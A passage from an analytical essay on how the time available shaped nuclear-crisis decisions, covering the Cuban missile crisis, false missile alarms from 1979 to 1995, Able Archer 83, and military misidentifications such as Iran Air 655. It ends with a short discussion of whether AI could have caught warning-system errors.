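If one side sets a 24-hour deadline and each message takes 11 hours to arrive, a question and its answer use up 22 hours, leaving two for both governments to think. If each message takes ten minutes, they have more than 23 hours. This was close to the real situation on the night of October 27, because Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that Washington needed a commitment by the next day.

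Khrushchev avoided the problem by having his acceptance read out on Moscow radio. The news reached Washington at 9 a.m. on October 28, within minutes of when the Moorestown radar crew expected a warhead to hit Florida. Welch and Blight write that workmen in Cuba were dismantling the missile sites within three hours of the broadcast. Radio was fast but public, so the broadcast couldn't include the part of the bargain about Turkey, which had to stay secret.

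Officials in Washington saw the problem during the crisis. On October 23 they asked the president's science adviser to review communications, and three days later a subcommittee was working on worldwide communications problems, according to the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 26* (1962). In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct cable link between Washington and Moscow.

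The hotline was a teleprinter, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Its designers made transmission fast but left leaders time to think. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated. Writing gave both sides a text to study and lowered the risk that a tired leader would mishear something or blurt out a threat.

People who draw a general lesson in favour of slowness from October 1962 have to deal with the lesson its participants drew, which was that communication had been too slow. Kennedy complained in his December interview that it had taken "many weeks" to get an answer to an earlier Soviet note through the State Department and the allies, and said that with such delays "you can wait while the world collapses". A faster message leaves more time for a decision and doesn't bring any weapon closer to its target, whereas a faster air strike shortens the other side's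 time and is much harder to take back.

Faster messages might have done some harm even in 1962. Kennedy's reply on October 27 accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter and did not publicly answer the second. With a teleprinter between them, Khrushchev could have insisted within minutes on a public promise about Turkey, and Kennedy would have had to say yes or no. The delay helped both of them by leaving some ambiguity.

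### Would an air strike have led to nuclear war?

The case for Kennedy's six days of deliberation is strongest if the strike he first wanted would have been a catastrophe. It would almost certainly have left some missiles intact. The Badger Herald (2002) reported, from documents released that year, that American intelligence had located only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba. If bombers had destroyed 90 percent of the 33, about three would have survived, along with the nine that nobody had found.

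The Soviets also had more nuclear weapons on the island than Washington knew. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that the warheads arrived on October 4 and that American intelligence never detected them there. Dozens were for short-range weapons meant for use against an invasion.

None of this made nuclear war certain. The surviving missiles would have needed working launchers, warheads brought from storage, and hours of preparation. The officer in charge of the warheads, Col. Nikolai Beloborodov, later wrote that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". On October 22, Moscow ordered Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without permission, and repeated the order on October 27. But an air strike on October 18 would have come before either order. Soviet veterans disagree about whether Pliyev then had Khrushchev's spoken permission to use the short-range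 weapons if he lost contact with Moscow during an invasion.

The more likely danger was a chain of reprisals. On October 27 McNamara worked through one in which the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union attacked the American missiles in Turkey, and NATO had to respond, at the very least by attacking the Soviet Black Sea fleet. LeMay thought the Soviet Union would not retaliate for an attack on Cuba, because the United States had many times more nuclear weapons that could reach the other side's territory. He may have been right, since Khrushchev never put his forces on an alert comparable to the American one and backed down without being attacked.

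Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air strike had a 50 percent chance of provoking a Soviet military response, and that this response had a 30 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. The strike would then have carried a 15 percent risk of nuclear war, which would have been a terrible gamble. Kennedy's delay was therefore very valuable even if the strike would probably not have led to nuclear war.

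### Time, fear and judgement

Time to think can't have been the whole explanation, because people who had the same amount of it reached opposite conclusions. The Joint Chiefs recommended an attack at the beginning and were still recommending one on October 27. Kennedy made his most careful choices that day, when he was tired and believed he had only a few hours. Welch and Blight conclude that by then he was so inclined to trade away the missiles in Turkey that the odds of the United States choosing war were close to zero. Kennedy had even secretly arranged for U Thant to propose the trade if nothing else worked. Their estimate may be too confident, since Kennedy also approved calling up air reserve squadrons that an invasion would need, but it fits the tapes better than the idea that he was about to attack.

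In *Nuclear Folly* (2021), Plokhy gives fear much of the credit for keeping the peace. He describes two leaders who repeatedly misread each other but pulled back because both were frightened of nuclear war. Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) gives a larger part to luck and to individuals such as Arkhipov. Time could still have mattered in both accounts, since a frightened leader needs a way out and the ExComm hadn't found one in the first days. But fear could have made the leaders pull back quickly, and luck doesn't depend on deliberation.

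A shortage of time may even have helped to end the crisis. Welch and Blight list reasons why the ExComm felt rushed on October 27: surveillance was becoming too dangerous to continue without a large attack on the air defences, foreign support might fade, and troops waiting in Florida would become less ready to fight. Accidents were also piling up, and each extra day on alert risked another, such as a U-2 getting lost or a guard shooting at a bear. Both leaders made concessions within 24 hours of the worst of these events. If they had believed they had another month, they might have bargained harder while the risks kept growing.

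The peaceful outcome by itself is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose that under one theory deliberation made the crisis fairly safe, with a 10 percent chance of war, and under another deliberation had no effect and the chance was 30 percent. Peace was the more likely result under both. Someone who first thought the two theories equally plausible should, on learning that there was no war, raise their confidence in the first only from 50 to about 56 percent.

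The tapes and notes, in which advisers object to the air strike and the president changes his mind, are better evidence. They are good evidence that two or three days can improve a decision when the people making it disagree and are free to say so. But they apply to a government choosing how to respond to weapons that are not yet in the air. Kennedy was also fairly sure that the United States could retaliate whatever happened, so waiting was less risky for him than for a leader who might lose everything in a first strike. And he never had to decide within the few minutes that a missile warning allows. The Moorestown crew's mistake came closest to that, but it was over before anyone could have asked him to decide.

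## What the later false alarms show

Kennedy had days to respond to the missiles in Cuba. By the late 1970s, American and Soviet warning systems were supposed to help leaders respond to missiles already in flight, which left only minutes. Several times these systems reported attacks that weren't happening. Four of the false alarms became famous:

| | Time available | Source of the error | What exposed it | How far up it went |
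|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | As little as 15 minutes before impact | A simulated attack on live displays | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Senior officers in an emergency conference |
| June 3, 1980 | As little as 15 minutes before impact | A faulty chip | Satellites and radars detected nothing, and displays disagreed | Senior officers in an emergency conference |
| September 26, 1983 | About 30 minutes before impact | Sunlight reflected off clouds | A duty officer's judgement | The Soviet General Staff |
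| January 25, 1995 | About 8 minutes for the president to decide | A research rocket that looked like a missile | The rocket's path | President Yeltsin, though this is disputed |

### Two possible threats a week

After the alarms of June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explained how warnings moved through the system. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed data from satellites and radars. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all three, so officers there could compare NORAD's analysis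 with the original data.

When something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

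From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147, about two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

One of the four false alarms began in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible impact area included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, joined the threat assessment conference call within a minute. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended five minutes after it began, once NORAD had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

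An alarm on October 3, 1979, was more worrying. A radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was actually tracking an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described picking up the phone and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

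Odom thought the rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to bring in the secretary of defense and the national security adviser. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that the White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly. But the president would have heard only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made", and faster communications would not have improved it.

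### When the computers were wrong and the sensors were right

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the incident is still named for that tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false attack data came from software for testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it had reached the live display. After investigators had worked on the problem for four months, NORAD's commander reported that they could not reproduce the failure.

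*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for the president. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

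By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command plane, which left without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that missile crews received the warning, strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch. Both accounts could be true if the warning reached the crews without a formal order to change their alert level.

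The false alarms of 1980 began with a test message that NORAD continually sent to the other posts. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and turned some of the zeros into twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes a first, six-second incident on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles.

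At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, soon afterwards, 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose display got its data by a different route and showed no missiles. Twelve minutes after SAC's first warning, the Pentagon's display began showing missiles too, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers saw that the numbers fit no sensible plan of attack and differed from one command post to another.

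*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that the right people recognised the mistake within two or three minutes. SAC's alert still lasted 33 minutes. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was following the checklist for a threat assessment conference.

Engineers then installed a program to recognise the error and stop it. Three days later the error came back, the program failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

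The most famous story from this period may be from the same night. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the repeated twos in the missile counts seem to fit June 3 better.

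Brown told Carter that SAC's crews had to react quickly to any warning, however unlikely, because their bombers now waited on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s, some armed bombers had always been in the air. This supports Schelling's defence of the airborne bombers, that they let a government wait for better evidence. After June 1980, SAC gave up a little speed to prevent needless alerts, telling its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

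### When the satellite was wrong

In September 1983, the error was in the sensor itself. The Soviet Union had just put its early-warning satellites into service to double the warning time its radars gave. According to Forden and colleagues, the designers had the satellites view American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But shortly after midnight on September 26, the sun, a satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected far more sunlight than usual into the satellite's sensors. The program meant to filter out such reflections failed, according to RFE/RL.

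In a bunker south of Moscow, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov's screen showed one missile launch and eventually five. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says that the staff spent 15 seconds in shock and that Petrov decided within five minutes, largely on a guess, that the alarm was false. Petrov knew the system had flaws and thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Radar couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles that far away would still have been below the horizon.

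Retellings have exaggerated this incident. The computer had already sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically when Petrov called headquarters to say it was false. Yet The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that he averted a panicked retaliation by not telling his superiors, and Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain" if he had reported an attack.

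Podvig, on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), points out that at least three more command centres stood between Petrov's and a decision. Even if all of them had believed the alarm, the most drastic next step would have been the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. Soviet forces would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House also says that the preliminary command might have followed.

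Podvig is more convincing about what the Soviet Union planned to do than about what frightened leaders would have done. He acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. By Surikov's account, some of those leaders didn't trust their missiles to survive a first strike. So Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war that night, but confirming the attack would have removed one of the few checks that didn't depend on a computer. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit so that it could always see the missile fields from two angles.

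### A real rocket and a lost letter

On January 25, 1995, Norway and the United States launched a rocket from an island off Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Norway had sent its neighbours a letter about the launch a month earlier, but it never reached the Russian radar crews. The rocket was bigger than any of the 607 that Norwegian scientists had launched since 1962, and on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine.

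*NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998) put David Hoffman's Washington Post report on the incident into the Congressional Record. The report explains why uncertain warnings tend to be passed up the chain of command. A designer of Russia's nuclear command system told Hoffman that the radar operators could be reprimanded for causing a panic but were also afraid of missing an attack. They therefore reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty, also afraid of being blamed for a disaster, passed the alert to the top. According to Hoffman, a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before missiles landed would have had about eight minutes to decide.

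The rocket was real, so a second radar would not have exposed the mistake. To recognise it, the crew had to see where the rocket was going. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes the early-warning officers as saying they quickly saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and posed no danger to Russia.

President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time and had followed the rocket's whole flight with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger three out of ten. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that the authorities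 never disclosed the details. Yeltsin and the officers who ran the warning system had reasons to exaggerate. He was losing prestige in the war in Chechnya, and they were trying to stop another service from taking over the system.

The more alarming accounts depend on changing the facts. Blair's (1997) timeline follows the real events until Russian officers see that the rocket is heading out to sea, then switches to a fictional ending in which the president orders a launch. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that Russia might have launched if the alarm had come during a political crisis. That is possible, but even in a crisis a single missile would have been a strange way to begin an attack. The best reason to take a lone missile seriously was the fear that one high-altitude explosion could blind Russia's radars before a larger strike.

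### Able Archer and a program that counted warning signs

The Soviet Union also tried to detect an attack weeks or months before any launch. In a secret speech in 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike.

The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad received lists of signs to look for.

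A computer model supported this effort. According to a 1990 review of the episode by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined thousands of military, economic and political measures into a single score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The score did not measure how likely anyone was to attack the Soviet Union.

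The reports from abroad had a different bias, because Moscow asked its officers for signs of war preparations and so heard much less about normal life. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that colleagues who didn't believe their own alarming reports sent them in because Moscow had asked for them.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons using new procedures. Participants sometimes mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". The National Security Archive found that such details matched the signs of war preparations on the KGB's lists. An exercise is meant to resemble preparations for war, so it will produce many of the same signs.

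Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten signs appears in 90 percent of real preparations for war and 60 percent of large exercises. Seeing one sign then multiplies the odds of war preparations rather than an exercise by 1.5. A program that treats all ten signs as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 17. If all ten signs come from the same exercise plan, the program is counting the same evidence repeatedly, and the correct multiplier may be close to 1.5.

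People still disagree about how close this came to war. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, about photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany during the exercise.

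An American intelligence estimate in 1984, however, concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. Col. Gen. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, said he never got close to launching. Soviet documents released since then show that senior officials were afraid "to varying degrees". They suggest that the 1984 estimate understated Soviet fear, but fear and some extra alertness fall well short of a decision to attack.

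Perroots saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind. If a rule had automatically matched the Soviet alert, the KGB would have had another sign of war to report.

### What a few minutes are worth

The incidents can't show how often a check would finish too late, but a simple model can illustrate the problem. Suppose officers need three minutes on average to expose a false alarm, and that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which many alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. Then

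*share of false alarms still unresolved after T minutes = exp(−T/3)*

With these invented numbers, 19 percent of false alarms are unresolved after five minutes, 3.6 percent after ten and 1.8 percent after twelve. If a leader has ten minutes to decide, software that adds two minutes halves the share of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline, while shortening the deadline to five minutes makes that share about five times larger.

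Faster checking also helps if the deadline stays at ten minutes, as the conditional view holds. If the average check falls from three minutes to two, only 0.7 percent of false alarms are still unresolved after ten minutes. But if the armed forces respond by halving the deadline to five minutes, 8.2 percent are unresolved when it arrives, more than before they adopted the software.

The alarms that outlast the checks are also the most convincing. If the odds of a real attack are 1 to 1,000 when an alarm begins, and checks never dismiss a real attack, then ten minutes of checking would rule out most false alarms and raise the odds that a remaining alarm is real to about 1 to 36. A president would see only these remaining alarms, and would have some reason to take them seriously even though nearly all would still be false.

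The exponential curve is only a rough guide. On that curve, an alarm that has puzzled officers for five minutes is no closer to an answer than a new one, but some questions are settled at a fixed time, such as when missiles should appear on radar. Standing down can also take longer than finding the answer. In the alarm of June 3, 1980, people knew the answer in three minutes but took another half hour to stand everyone down.

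Two published models take different approaches to the risk that a false alarm leads to nuclear war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, focused on whether false alarms could be resolved in the time available, especially during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, used fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that could lead to disaster. They also estimated how often crises occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm.

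The later model is more useful because it estimates the risk of a launch rather than of an unresolved alarm. But it requires the probability that leaders would launch during an unresolved alarm, which nobody can measure. The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months amount to about 2.7 a year. If all were false alarms, 3.6 percent of such alarms would last ten minutes, and leaders would launch in one out of a hundred of those, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If they would launch in one out of ten thousand, it is about 1 in 100,000. If Podvig is right that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions, the Soviet figure could be lower still.

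### What a second sensor adds

Suppose again that an alarm has odds of 1 to 1,000 of being a real attack, and that a second, independent sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. If the second sensor confirms the alarm, the odds rise to 95 to 1,000, or about 1 to 11. If a third independent sensor of the same quality also confirms it, the odds rise to about 9 to 1 in favour of a real attack. If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 20,000.

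As with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms, the third sensor would be much less useful if it made the same mistakes as the second. If it confirms half of the second sensor's false alarms, the final odds are only about 1 to 6. In June 1980, the displays at SAC and the Pentagon appeared to give separate warnings, but both got their false numbers from the same device at NORAD.

If a crisis has already led officials to put the odds of an attack at 1 to 20, one confirmation from the second sensor raises them to nearly 5 to 1 in favour. Officers could then believe a false alarm that they would doubt in a quiet year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension with making people sceptical in 1979.

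### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the events of November 1979 were reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden the computer and the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980 and denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. There is good evidence for this view, since officers checked the warnings against the sensors within minutes and nobody took an irreversible step.

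But by June 1980, Brown was telling Carter that the repeated failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also feared that crews would get so used to false alarms that they would ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack while still looking for the source of the false data.

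Sagan argues that the outcome also depended on luck. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the computer errors, the sensors might have seemed to confirm the false warning. American precautions could also have alarmed Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists later asked whether a Soviet response to an American alert might start a chain reaction, a defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

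If a false alarm had ended in nuclear war, nobody would be around to write its history, so the surviving record contains only peaceful endings. Suppose each of the four incidents had a 10 percent chance of leading to war. All four would still have ended peacefully 66 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. As with October 1962, the details of how people avoided disaster are better evidence than the peaceful endings.

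The public record is also incomplete. Brown wanted to fix the computers "with a minimum of publicity", and the May 28 incident was unknown until the government released his memo decades later. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own training-tape accident in the 1970s, but almost nothing is known about it. The stories that do become public, however, tend to grow more dramatic, as those about Petrov and Yeltsin did.

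### Would AI have caught these errors?

Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and notice when a sensor is faulty. Much simpler measures were enough to deal with the American errors. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, changed the format of its test message and added checks on outgoing warnings. In its 1981 audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO expected these changes to prevent a repeat. AI might have found the faulty chip sooner, but so would a screen showing NORAD what it was sending to everyone else, and NORAD didn't have one until afterwards.

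The Soviet error was harder to catch. Software trained on many years of reflections from clouds might well have recognised it, and Forden and colleagues say that Russia later built up an excellent record of such events. But in 1983 the system was new and had no such record. Its designers were proud that a computer, not a person, assessed the signals. A modern program trained on simulated attacks could have the same weakness, since simulations can include only the problems their writers have thought of.

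In 1995, the most useful AI might have been an ordinary office assistant that identified the Norwegian letter as important and sent it to the radar crews. A program that analyzed only radar data would have detected a rocket larger than any of the 607 before it, rising from a likely direction of attack. It could have calculated the rocket's path faster than the crew, but neither could have told where the rocket was going until it had flown for a while.

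AI might also have made some of these errors harder to reject. Petrov doubted the computer partly because he knew how badly it worked. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official whose software gives a 94 percent probability of a launch, with nobody able to reconstruct how it reached that figure.

Such a figure could be badly misleading. Suppose the software correctly identifies 94 percent of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 6 percent of other cases. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a warning raises them only to about 1 to 64. An official who reads "94 percent" as the chance that missiles are coming would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 60, and would need to know how rare attacks are to see why.

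Nazir and Imtiaz recommend a "default-to-delay" rule, under which unusual data would slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. The Pentagon duty officer in October 1979 did something similar by waiting for a second radar, although Odom thought the rules called for a wider alert. A program that followed those rules exactly would have woken the secretary of defense because of a falling piece of rocket. But a real missile from a nearby submarine could land while the system was still waiting, and an enemy that knew about the rule could send unusual data on purpose to cause a delay.

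## When quick military responses deterred and when they went wrong

A delay can let a real attack succeed, but historians can rarely prove that a fast response prevented one, because they would have to know what the opponent intended and what it would have done if the response had been slower.

### The nuclear alert of October 1973

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The United States and the Soviet Union arranged a ceasefire for October 22, but Israel kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. According to the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003), Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had secretly told Israel that it could break the ceasefire. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, protested over the hotline. Late on October 24 he wrote to President Nixon that the two countries should restrain Israel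 together, and that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States refused.

Nixon was reportedly asleep, and Kissinger and the White House chief of staff decided not to wake him. Kissinger called the other senior officials together, and within about two hours of receiving the letter they put US forces on DEFCON 3, the highest alert since the Cuban crisis. They had some reason to hurry, since Soviet airborne divisions were also on alert. JTA described CIA briefings, declassified decades later, that mention a Soviet ship suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. A written reply in Nixon's name went to the Soviet embassy several hours after the alert began.

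The next day the Soviet Union dropped its demand and accepted a UN force without American or Soviet troops. If Moscow had been about to intervene, as Washington feared, the fast response clearly succeeded.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, an insider's account of the Politburo's debate, makes it doubtful that the American alert in 1973 deterred a Soviet intervention. The Soviet general staff had not planned to intervene, and the Politburo never approved it. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, agreed that the army was not ready for immediate action. Brezhnev then suggested not answering the alert at all. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the others liked the idea. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, also blames the crisis on bad management rather than a Soviet attempt to exploit the war.

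The lack of a plan on October 25 doesn't prove that Moscow would never have sent troops. If Israel had destroyed the Third Army, Brezhnev might have felt obliged to act on his letter, and the alert may have made him less willing to. But the United States also pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army, which removed much of his reason to intervene. It is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the concession. It is even harder to see what the two-hour response achieved, since no Soviet force was about to land in Egypt that night. The alert did no harm largely because Brezhnev ignored it, much as Kennedy had held back the planned retaliation for the U-2 shootdown.

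### Troops for Kuwait in October 1994

A stronger case comes from the Persian Gulf, three years after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a RAND study, give this sequence:

- **October 4:** Saddam Hussein orders two armoured divisions of the Republican Guard to within about 20 kilometres of Kuwait. Iraqi strength in the area rises from 50,000 troops to about 80,000.
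- **October 8:** President Clinton orders ground troops, ships and aircraft to the Gulf.
- **October 9:** Saddam has moved a third division forward, and Clinton sends another 36,000 troops and 51 aircraft.
- **October 10:** Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations announces a withdrawal.
- **October 11:** About 19,000 US personnel are in the region or on their way, and 44,500 more are at some stage of deployment.
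- **October 20:** With the Iraqi divisions back in their usual positions, the United States cancels plans to send a further 174,000.

Iraq announced its retreat while its troops still greatly outnumbered the Americans who had arrived. If the deployment deterred Saddam, he was probably reacting as much to the forces he expected as to those already there. The first American companies got there quickly because the army had stored their heavy equipment in Kuwait well before the crisis and only had to fly in the soldiers. This preparation sped up the action step. Clinton still took four days to give the order, which left time to see what the Iraqi divisions were doing.

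Whether Saddam meant to invade is still in dispute. In a recorded conversation from about October 9 or 10, he told his inner circle that he had moved the divisions to create a crisis, so that France, Russia and China would help get UN sanctions lifted. He had planned to end the crisis by having Iraq announce that the troops were withdrawing to complete their training elsewhere, which is close to what the ambassador said on October 10.

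This suggests that Saddam was bluffing and withdrew when he had planned to. But he was speaking after Clinton had ordered the first deployment, and he may have been claiming that he had always planned to retreat. Ra'ad al-Hamdani, a Republican Guard general, later said that Saddam's son Qusay had told commanders that Iraq would invade Kuwait again. Saddam also seems to have thought that Haiti and North Korea were keeping the United States busy.

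Frederick and colleagues think Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but kept the option of going further if the Americans did little. They acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus, partly because he hid his intentions even from close advisers. If Frederick and colleagues are right, a slow response would have been dangerous, and this is probably the best modern example of a fast response that helped. The kind of force also mattered, because Saddam's regime feared that ground troops might overthrow it and worried less about air strikes.

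### Iran Air 655

The danger of reacting slowly is easier to see for the captain of a warship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired back, and every American captain in the Gulf knew that the Navy held its captain responsible.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

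The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Adm. William Fogarty, found that Capt. Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The F-14 label probably came from the signal of a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, which an operator mistakenly linked to the airliner. Fogarty's investigators thought that men under stress, who already expected an attack, had interpreted new information to fit that expectation.

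The crew's error was almost the opposite of automation bias, since they believed one another over correct data on their own screens. Automation may still have contributed. According to a later explanation, the computers that shared data between ships gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If Rogers asked about the old number, the answer he got accurately described the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

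Rogers let the aircraft come closer than the distance at which he had first planned to shoot, while his crew and another ship broadcast warnings that the airliner's pilots either didn't hear or didn't realise were for them. An extra minute or a better display might have revealed the mistake. The large screens in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so someone had to read it off a smaller screen. Faster and clearer assessment would have given him more of his three minutes and forty seconds to think, as the conditional view suggests.

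Some historians think the disaster helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire with Iraq later that month, because its leaders believed the United States had attacked deliberately and was entering the war. Iran was also losing battles and running out of money, which may be enough to explain the decision. If the shootdown did influence Iran's leaders, it was because they misunderstood it, and the same misunderstanding could as easily have led them to retaliate.

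### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had to be ready to stop ballistic missiles at very short notice. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles, apparently successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

A British Tornado was returning to Kuwait on March 23 when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly wasn't working. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had no working link to a headquarters that might have had better information. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado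 as its path changed.

On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. After the Tornado shootdown, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a false missile track appeared and headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired without further orders. The Soviet preliminary command was also meant to prepare a launch without starting one, and this accident shows how a single forgotten setting can cause an order to prepare to result in a launch.

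The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriots had been operating in a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles and its air force didn't fly, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, compared with nine real ones.

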